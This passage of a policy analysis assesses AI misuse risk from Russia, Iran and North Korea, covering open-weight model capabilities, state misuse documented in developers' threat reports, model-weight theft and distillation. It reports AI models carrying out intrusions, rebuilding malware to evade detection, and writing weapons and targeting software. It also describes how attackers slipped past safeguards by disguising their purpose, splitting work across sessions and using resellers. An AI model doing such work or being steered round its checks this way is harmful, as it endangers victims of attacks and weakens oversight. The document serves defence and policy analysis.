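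Repeated failure would set an attacker back more on a real network than in this simulation, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The simulation also contained a planted route, and the testers gave the models initial access to the network. CAISI concludes only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself when someone directs it to. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the simulated attack.

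A later test suggests that the gap is smaller on easier tasks. The Geek's *DeepSeek Matches OpenAI's Closed Model on Some Network-Hacking Tasks*, a Russian news report, says that the testing company Vals had models carry out multi-stage instructions on imitation corporate networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, while a hacking model that OpenAI gives only to trusted partners completed 81%. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3.

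### What it takes to run such a model

At one byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3's weights fill 2.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so:

**2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 chips**

Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut this to 18 chips, with some loss of quality. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so a more realistic minimum at one byte per parameter is 40 chips, or five standard eight-chip servers. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster imply a price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 40 chips would cost $1.2 million to $2 million.

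Running one copy of Kimi K3 takes forty H100 chips, or 0.04% of the 100,000-chip cluster needed to train a frontier model. The 10,000 processors reported in Russian data centres could run 250 copies at once if they were all H100s. North Korea is more limited by the number of chips it can get, but smuggling forty is much easier than smuggling thousands. Its operators could also rent computing time, or run a smaller, older model on a gaming card.

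| Route | Delay behind the best closed models | What holds the state back |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed model | none, once it is on sale | safeguards, monitoring and bans |
| Large open-weight model | about 4 to 10 months | 20 to 40 data-centre chips, or a rented service |
| Small model on a gaming card | often a couple of years, by Toner's rough estimate (below) | very little |
| Own training run | about two and a half years for Russia | chips and engineers |

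These delays are measured from the release of the closed model and don't include the time a state needs to set up a model, build tools around it and train staff. Nobody has published good figures for how long that takes in any of the three countries.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had similarly argued that adaptation should complement restrictions on AI capabilities.

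Toner, an AI policy researcher, distinguishes two policy goals. A government might want to track whoever has the best model at any time, which is feasible because only a few developers can afford to build one. Or it might want to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, out of the wrong hands. That gets harder every year as the cost of reaching the capability falls. She compares it to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

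Developers can lengthen her buffer by delaying the release of open equivalents, and better forecasting can give defenders an earlier start. Her suggestions for using the time include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, building the newest models into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as a sketch.

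Whether 4 to 10 months is enough depends on the defence. Installing a software patch can take much longer than writing one. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, which the American and British governments attribute to North Korea, spread using an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and unknown leakers had published in April. It hit hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had patched the underlying flaw two months earlier, which gave organisations enough time to install the patch, but many hadn't. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise find that the AI-assisted campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

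Biological defences take longer. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was a record, but it took longer than any of the lags above, and most of the world waited much longer for doses. Before an attack, defenders wouldn't know which pathogen to make a vaccine against. Toner therefore favours broad-spectrum drugs and faster production, which take years to develop, along with masks and DNA screening, which governments could put in place sooner.

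Defenders may already have run out of time to prepare for widely available AI that helps novices make known pathogens. Toner argues that this buffer period began when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. The report concerned Deep Research, a tool based on OpenAI's o3 model. By January 2026, Kimi K2.5, an open model, scored slightly higher than o3 on Epoch's general index. General scores are a poor guide to laboratory biology, so this doesn't prove that the dangerous capability has spread, but defenders can't safely assume that it hasn't.

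### Whether being behind makes a capability less harmful

The spread of old capabilities might not matter much if defenders always have better AI than attackers. By the time North Korea can run today's best model, an American company could be using next year's to protect itself. Toner accepts that this will work to some extent in some cases, but defenders still have to put the better model to use before the attack comes. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders can also run far more copies of their models.

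Having a better model than the opponent matters most where two sides compete directly and both keep adapting, as in financial trading. Hacking a well-run company is partly like this, but even there the defender may not need the better model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fended off OpenAI's models in July 2026 with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models.

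Many targets hardly adapt at all. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against the same defences in every run they completed. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The result doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, nobody was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Still, if an open model reaches the level of GPT-6 Astra in 2027, a network that still has Zero Energy's defences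 will be exposed to it, even if the frontier has moved far ahead.

In biology, a lead may help even less. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. For pathogens and neglected computer systems, then, the harm depends largely on a model's absolute capability, and a state that is months behind could do the same damage months later.

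## Misuse of frontier models by actors linked to these states

A government that cannot build a frontier model can still misuse one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft regularly publish their security teams' findings, which include many Russian, Iranian and North Korean cases of misuse. Nearly all of these involve spying, theft, propaganda, surveillance or conventional weapons. Such harms can be severe for the victims but fall far short of a catastrophe, so concluding that misuse by these states could cause one requires further argument.

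Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than without it. Anthropic tries to judge it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Added risk is the risk an actor creates beyond what other actors would have created anyway. If AI lets Russian spies read twice as many embassies' mail, their uplift is large, but the added risk of catastrophe is close to zero.

### Spying and theft

The best-documented Russian case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, think tanks and makers of military drones.

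Claude did much of the work. It researched targets, set up the infrastructure for deceptive emails, ran commands inside victims' networks and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also tested the group's malware against security products and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Defenders could once count on slowing hackers down by learning to recognise their tools, because the hackers then had to spend time making new ones. Automated rebuilding removes that delay. The human operators directed the intrusions and stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

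The 20 organisations include some that the group only scouted or planned to attack. But the group did take mail from at least eight organisations, steal the complete development software for a drone's vision system, and copy over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers who the American and British governments say work for Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had separately described one part of the operation, the theft of data from hotel guests, in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source for that part.

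North Korean hackers appear to have used AI more for preparation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean group, APT45, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google thinks the resulting collection of attack tools would have been impractical to manage without AI, but it does not name a victim. Earlier, OpenAI banned North Korean accounts that had used ChatGPT to help write malware and deceptive emails. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Russian, North Korean, and Chinese Hackers Misusing ChatGPT for Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the accounts overlapped with a known campaign against diplomatic missions in South Korea.

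By November 2026, suspected North Korean hackers were also attacking their targets' AI tools. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that Google found a group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE had tampered with the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during attacks on cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe. When staff opened the tool, it installed a backdoor.

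North Korea's remote workers may have gained the most from AI. They get programming jobs at foreign companies under false identities and pass much of their pay to the regime. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of them used Claude to get through interviews and then do the job. They apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. Microsoft reported the same year that such workers used AI to alter photographs on identity documents and CVs, and that it had suspended 3,000 of their email accounts. The attribution to North Korea is unusually firm because American courts have convicted people who helped run the scheme.

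UN experts estimated in 2024 that these workers earn North Korea $250 million to $600 million a year. Some of the money probably pays for missiles and nuclear weapons, which indirectly connects an ordinary fraud to catastrophic risk. The developers' reports do not show how much of the income depends on AI, and the scheme was large before language models were much help.

Iranian hackers have used AI mostly to research people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes a government-backed group, APT42, using models to search for official email addresses. The Israeli site ynet's *גוגל* adds that by September 2026 the group was also using them to develop attack tools. Anthropic found another actor with apparent Iranian links who supplied a list of targets and had Claude run a system for profiling hundreds of people in Israel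 and in Jewish organisations abroad. Anthropic does not name the actor, state its confidence in the attribution, or report what the actor did with the profiles.

### Weapons and military targeting

In the most alarming weapons case in Anthropic's report, a cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of over 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The members used Claude in place of software engineers, assigning separate copies to write guidance software, do research and review the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests but missed others, partly because the members hid their purpose and split the work across sessions.

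The cell supplied the hardware and some expertise, and test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, since within hours the members asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. However, they had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, so banning their accounts did not end the programme.

Anthropic places the cell in northern Yemen but does not name an organisation or government behind it. The Houthis, an armed movement that Iran supplies with weapons, control much of that area. That makes an Iranian connection plausible, but the report does not establish one.

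A case involving US naval forces has a more direct link to Iran. An actor had Claude write software that compiled public information into targeting handbooks. The information included names of American personnel from photo captions, identifiers broadcast by ships and aircraft, and known flaws in shipboard equipment. The actor chose the subject and directed the collection. The work produced targeting recommendations, but Anthropic reports no attack that used them. Anthropic describes the actor only as having an Iranian "nexus", though the same account developed software for Iranian state systems.

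Other cases in the report vary widely in how close the actors were to a government:

| Actor | What AI did | What people did | Known result | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone developers in Russia | Wrote software for a swarm that could choose targets and detonate without a human decision | Designed the project and connected real electronics | Simulations and hardware tests; no reported strike | Probably freelancers; their claims of state funding are unverified |
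| Procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Found intermediaries and drafted purchase documents | Chose the goods and briefed a director on avoiding European controls | One order described as already shipped | By the manager's own account; some customers unconfirmed |
| Two Iranian security units | Built surveillance tools and analysed social media | Collected data and maintained files on citizens | One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year | High confidence |

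Blocking these users would have less effect if open models could do the same jobs. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives some idea of how well open models would do. Models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a car, then revised it after each test flight. When the car was moving at road speed, Claude Opus 5's software hit it on 47% of launches, compared with 1.6% for software from the open-weight Kimi K3.

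The gap was much smaller when the models had to work out where people lived from a week of their social media posts. Kimi K3's median error was 26 kilometres, against 20 for the best Claude model. Judging by these tests, a state that lost access to American models would lose considerable help with weapons software but little help with finding people. The tests did not involve flying a drone, and Anthropic, which sells safeguarded models, benefits if readers worry about unsafeguarded ones.

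### Propaganda

The most successful influence operation in the developers' reports relied heavily on people. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian operation that ran the Social Research Center, a fake research institute in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators tricked local people into working there. The staff interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's models produced some public material and much of the operators' internal paperwork, but the staff appear to have written most of the original content.

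The operation probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. OpenAI rated it five on a six-level impact scale, higher than any other operation it had disrupted. OpenAI traced the accounts to Russia but did not identify who was ultimately in charge. The operators' reports are poor evidence of their success, because the operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved.

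An Iranian operation exposed at the same time used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets. It used ChatGPT to edit the articles and draft the pitches, and the outlets' editors chose to publish the articles. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a hired company.

Operations that used AI mainly to produce social media posts reached fewer people. AI has made persuasive text easy to generate, but an audience that trusts the source is still hard to get. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* notes that ChatGPT wrote promotional posts for the International Burke Institute, another Russian front, but not its website content. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the operation's reach was modest and most posts got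 few views. Anthropic likewise found that the widest genuine audiences came through state radio and television, which Russia had before it had language models.

### What the developers cannot see

These reports are probably reliable about the particular accounts they describe, since the developers have the users' prompts, but they are weak evidence of how common misuse is. Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable or new, and it states that they are not typical. Developers may also choose cases partly for commercial reasons, and outside researchers usually cannot check the underlying data.

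Developers may also be catching only the careless users. Iranian propagandists hid behind foreign phone numbers and private networks, then told Claude where they worked. A more disciplined group would avoid that mistake. It could also use a reseller that mixes its traffic with other customers', or a provider that promises not to store conversations.

The use of open-weight models on private hardware, such as by the North Korean group Kimsuky, does not appear in these reports. A ban can also do little once a system no longer depends on the developer. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the finished platform runs on local models and kept working after Anthropic closed the account.

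Developers also often can't see how a model's output is used after it leaves their service. They may know that a model wrote malware but not whether anyone used it, or that it compiled a target list but not whether a missile strike followed. For all these reasons, the record is a minimum for what these states have done. It is also a minimum for what they could do with the best AI, because almost all the misuse that Anthropic reports involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its more heavily safeguarded Fable and Mythos models.

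### Whether cyberattacks could become catastrophic

In October 2025, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models gave hackers abilities they could not have got from public sources, as Cybernews' *Foreign threat actors adopting ChatGPT to bolster “old playbook” of attacks* reports. As of February 2026, Google had not seen state hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities" either, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. These findings are reassuring only if hackers cannot cause a catastrophe by doing familiar things faster.

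Automation has advanced since then. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in September Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. In November, Google described a framework that analysed and exploited flaws without human involvement, and linked it to activity against French websites. It did not link that activity to Russia, Iran or North Korea. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers were still mostly targeting known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a much larger scale.

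To cause mass death, a cyberattack would probably have to disable essential services over a wide area for weeks. Russia's past attacks did not come close. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

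Disabling many power and water companies is difficult partly because they use different equipment in different arrangements, so an attacker who breaks into one has to redo much of the work at the next. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attacker needs to disable at least 25 of 50 power companies at once and has a 10% chance at each. If the attempts are independent, the attacker would disable five companies on average, and the chance of reaching 25 is about one in a trillion. If AI raised the chance at each company to 50%, the chance of reaching 25 would be better than even.

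So doing familiar things better could matter a lot if AI improves the success rate and not just the number of attempts. There is some evidence that it does. Anthropic reports that AI makes obscure systems easy for criminals to understand and exploit, which weakens the protection that comes from having many different systems. But those criminals were mostly stealing data. Damaging a turbine or keeping a grid down also requires understanding the physical equipment, and none of the state-linked cases above involved an attempt to do either.

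Attacking a shared supplier is a shorter route to widespread disruption, because one breach can affect many customers without a separate attack on each. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a common estimate. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. More recently, criminals using Claude broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A state seeking widespread disruption would look for a supplier like that, and AI could help it search.

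The criminals' success also affects how much risk these states add. Anthropic finds that AI has given criminals and state services access to the same advanced capabilities, so that they now differ mainly in intent. Much of the risk from attacks that anyone might carry out for money would therefore exist without these states. Criminals account for less of the risk of an attack meant to keep a country's power off, because extortionists want their victims to stay able to pay. Russia has the most relevant experience of the three states, but it had that experience, and access to some foreign networks, long before it had AI.

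### State laboratories and the novice trial

Biological weapons could kill on a catastrophic scale, particularly if the agent is contagious. The US State Department's 2025 report on compliance with arms control agreements assesses that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme in breach of the treaty that bans them. It also assesses that North Korea has a dedicated national programme and can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins for use as weapons. It expresses concern about Iranian research, but does not claim that Iran has a comparable programme.

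All three governments deny having such weapons, and the United States publishes little of the evidence. American claims about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003 were badly wrong, so these assessments deserve some caution. The historical evidence about Moscow is much better. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing the treaty, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

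The only randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with this sort of laboratory work found no clear benefit. Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little relevant experience and gave them laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from genetic material. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the full set of core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

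With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% interval runs from a nine-point fall in the completion rate to a six-point rise, so AI access could have nearly doubled the rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. The result is evidence against dramatic claims about how much mid-2025 models helped beginners, but newer models may help more.

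The study of novices provides very little evidence about a state laboratory. Many of the novices' problems were practical, such as keeping cells alive and handling tiny volumes of liquid without contamination. A government can hire people who already have those skills. Its scientists would want help with different problems, like interpreting data or choosing which experiments to run. They can also recognise a wrong answer from a model that might mislead a novice for weeks.

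A state laboratory could still gain less from AI than a novice in relative terms but more in absolute terms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI doubles a novice's chance of making a dangerous agent from 0.1% to 0.2% and raises a state laboratory's chance from 30% to 36%. The laboratory's gain is 60 times the novice's, although only 60 such novices would match it. But if the laboratory could already make the agent without AI, AI may add almost nothing.

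No public trial has studied state weapons scientists. The nearest evidence is five cases in Anthropic's report, in which professional researchers in places where Claude is not available got access through relays, disguised servers or resellers. In one, a researcher spent weeks working with Claude on a plan to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards kept the work on its weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus.

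Anthropic does not name the countries or claim that any of the researchers meant harm. Claude is unavailable in Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, so the cases cannot be attributed to any one of them. A separate search of 30 days of activity from "adversarial state institutions" found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases show why safeguards designed for novices may not stop a state. Anthropic's filters are meant to keep beginners from making known biological weapons. They blocked little of the work on two toxin projects, because the same research could lead to painkillers or poisons. Even the researchers may not know which their government wants. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet programme believed their work was basic or defensive, so if one of them had honestly told a developer its purpose, the answer would have been misleading.

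Anthropic also says it was certain that its 2025 models would not meaningfully help experts with dangerous research, but that it can no longer be certain of this for its current models. This reflects the limits of its tests and does not show that the models give such help. But it suggests that, for Russia and North Korea, expert uplift is now a more important unknown than novice uplift.

A state may be reluctant to use a contagious weapon, because an epidemic would not stop at the border and governments can be deterred in ways that terrorist groups may not be. But a contagious agent could still escape by accident. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The outbreak ended there because anthrax rarely passes from person to person. If AI helps a weapons programme do more experiments on contagious agents, it also increases the opportunities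 for a leak that would not end so quickly.

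## Theft of model weights and copying of models

Nearly all the misuse described above involved either a hosted model, which the developer could monitor, or an open model some months behind the frontier. A state that stole the weights of a closed frontier model would have the newest capabilities, and the developer could not monitor how it used them. The shortage of chips that keeps Russia, Iran and North Korea from training such a model would then limit only their ability to run it.

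### What a thief gains

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, concentrates on the weights because they contain the results of everything expensive about training, including the chips, the data and the engineering. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and frontier training has become much more expensive since. A thief avoids these costs but still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), though an engineer may be able to work it out from the weights.

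A thief would also escape the developer's monitoring and could undo refusal training, as users of open models already can. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, says that the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama model showed how weak refusal training is.

Theft could therefore reduce a state's lag from months to nothing. It could also put the state ahead of paying customers, because developers finish and use models internally before releasing them.

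### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind them. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks in the class with the same number.

| Class | Typical operation | Examples | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
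| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state infrastructure | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

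Each level adds to the one before. At SL2, a company keeps its weights only on servers, not on staff laptops. SL3 gives fewer people access and makes them work through software that hinders copying. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is in use.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. In practice, a corrupt administrator might get past several layers at once.

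The weights' size also helps defenders. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 is 2.8 terabytes, which would take under three days to copy at 100 megabits per second but more than eight months at one megabit per second. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether companies could limit transfer speeds this tightly without crippling legitimate work.

### Where Russia, Iran and North Korea fit

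RAND does not assign any of the three states to a class. It comes closest with North Korea, citing its spending alongside American and Chinese figures to indicate the scale of well-resourced state hacking. The figure is $400 million to $800 million a year, but it comes from a 2015 BBC interview with a defector. If it is roughly right, North Korea could pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations a year. One OC5 operation would cost more than a year of this spending, and money alone would not buy the decades of accumulated access that RAND includes in that class.

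These placements are inferences from what each state has done. Russia belongs in OC4 for routine work and probably in OC5 for a few top priorities. North Korea's best groups look like OC4. Iran seems to fall between OC3 and OC4, although there is little evidence about its most skilled hackers.

RAND's experts also estimated how likely each class would be to succeed with particular methods:

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
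|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with outside code that the company uses | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribing or recruiting an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Using a large stock of unknown software flaws | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

These estimates are for an average technology company with SL1 security. An attack counts as successful if it completes one useful step towards stealing the weights, so the chance of a complete theft is lower. The experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 attackers than about weaker ones.

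### Evidence of capability

North Korea carried out its largest known theft by tampering with a supplier. In February 2025 its hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. They had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied Bybit's wallet software, and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. The page showed a routine transaction, so the staff approved a transfer that sent the money to the hackers.

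The skills North Korea uses to steal cryptocurrency would also help it attack an AI company, but stealing cryptocurrency takes one fraudulent approval, while stealing weights means moving terabytes without anyone noticing. Stolen cryptocurrency is also useful immediately, whereas making money from stolen weights is harder. Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia has too few chips to profit from selling access to a stolen model, and this applies even more to North Korea. North Korea might instead demand a ransom or sell the weights to another government, but a regime that mainly wants money has easier targets.

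North Korea has also been unusually successful at getting its people hired by foreign companies. In July 2024, the American security-training company KnowBe4 discovered that it had hired a North Korean software engineer, who began loading malware onto his work laptop as soon as it arrived. American prosecutors alleged in 2025 that someone involved in North Korea's remote-worker scheme had taken export-controlled technical data from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Most of these workers seem to want wages, though, and hold remote jobs well away from a company's most sensitive systems. An AI company at SL3 should be able to keep a new remote programmer from copying its weights, but the programmer might still learn how its systems fit together and which people to try to deceive next.

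Russia has a stronger record in stealthy espionage. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, the Midnight Blizzard group secretly added a backdoor to an update for widely used network-management software. According to 80,000 Hours, about 18,000 organisations received the backdoor, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion, including Microsoft, the security company FireEye and the Pentagon. They controlled each of those intrusions by hand and had about 14 months of undetected access.

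The same group broke into Microsoft's corporate email in late 2023 by guessing the password of an old test account. Microsoft later said the hackers used what they found to reach some of its source code. Both intrusions are good evidence that Russian intelligence can get deep into the systems of a large, well-funded technology company. Neither is known to have reached an AI model's weights.

Iranian hackers have at least shown that they can steal large amounts of data. In 2018 American prosecutors charged nine Iranians with stealing more than 31 terabytes from universities and other organisations, partly for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The hackers mostly used fake login pages to collect professors' passwords. A university library is a much easier target than a frontier developer, so the case is better evidence for placing Iran around OC3 than in OC4.

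### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

There is no publicly known theft of a leading closed model's weights. Llama's weights leaked in 2023, when the model was at or near the frontier, but Nevo points out that Meta was giving them to almost anyone who asked and planned to release them anyway. A model from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024. Neither leak required a sophisticated attack, and nobody has linked either to Russia, Iran or North Korea.

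The closest case at a leading American developer took place in 2023. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. According to press reports, the hacker took details of AI designs from employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

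The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that model weights are secure. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and its national security interviewees said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they know about never become public. A spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet and run it on its own machines, whereas a criminal gang would be more likely to sell or publish it, which would reveal the theft.

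### How secure the developers are

*Closing the AI Security Gap* judges leading AI companies to be broadly at SL3, enough to disrupt criminals and insiders but not states. The forum essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* quotes a similar claim from Anthropic, that it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic names organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams among these attackers, but in 2025 its policy explicitly excluded state programmes that specifically target the company.

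Even SL3 may be too high an estimate. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A company that allows this fails one of RAND's requirements for SL2, however good the rest of its security is. These are all claims or outside judgements, since no developer publishes enough for outsiders to check its security level.

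If leading developers are at SL3, an OC4 operation has a realistic chance against them. Russia and probably North Korea can mount such an operation. It could still fail, because attackers also have to find the weights, copy them and get them out before anyone reacts.

### After the theft

A thief would need roughly 20 to 40 H100 chips to run each copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, and closed frontier models may be larger. Russian banks and technology companies already employ people who run large models. North Korea's known experience is with programs that run small models on one machine, and spreading a very large model over dozens of chips is harder. Free software does much of that work for models with published designs. An unfamiliar architecture could delay a less experienced team, though probably by weeks rather than years.

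The stolen copy would also become outdated. Nevo thinks this matters for economic or strategic competition, although a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It matters less for misuse, where the harm depends largely on the model's absolute capabilities.

Open models limit what a thief gains by stealing a closed one. If open models continue to trail closed ones by 4 to 10 months, the thief gets a capability only that much earlier than someone who waits and downloads it. If open releases slowed or stopped, a stolen copy would keep its advantage for longer, and states would have more reason to steal. A secret theft would also shorten Toner's adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare before a capability spreads, without defenders knowing.

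### Stealing know-how

A spy could also steal the methods that make training cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods. Some of them fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation, which makes them harder to guard than terabytes of weights. The paper lists 44 ways to obtain them, and its experts thought several of these were feasible even for amateurs.

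Stolen methods are most useful to those with plenty of chips. Even with methods a year ahead of public knowledge, Russia would need all its known chips for well over a year to complete one frontier-scale training run. North Korea and Iran would gain even less, as far as outsiders know. Weights are a better target for states short of compute, while China could make much more use of stolen methods.

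### Distillation

Distillation copies a model's abilities but not its weights. The copier sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes a security problem when a rival does it through fake accounts.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of illicitly distilling Claude on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. Anthropic has since reported another illicit distillation case, which involved its Fable or Mythos-class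 models.

A rough calculation shows how little this might cost. Assume that each of the 16 million answers was 2,000 tokens long and cost $25 per million tokens. The copier would collect 32 billion tokens for about $800,000. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on all of them would take:

**6 × 10^11 × 3.2 × 10^10 ≈ 1.9 × 10^22 operations**

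At the speed assumed earlier, 100 H100s would finish in under six days. The copier would start from a capable open model, since 32 billion tokens are far too few to train a good one from scratch.

Russia has enough chips to copy a model by training another on its answers, and Russia's T-Bank already builds its models on Alibaba's Qwen. North Korea or Iran could probably do so on a smaller scale. Running thousands of accounts without the developer noticing would be harder, though North Korea has a lot of experience using false identities. All three countries would also need engineers who can choose useful questions and discard bad answers.

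Distillation has limits, however, because the new model learns mainly what the copier asks about and does not learn answers that the original refuses to give. A state could copy a good deal of coding skill this way, but safeguards would still make it harder to copy knowledge of dangerous biology. In 2024, RAND's experts gave OC4 attackers only a 20 to 40% chance of succeeding with distillation and OC5 attackers 40 to 60%, but warned that this could change rapidly. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the Chinese campaigns improved the resulting models, so the campaigns don't show that those estimates were too low.

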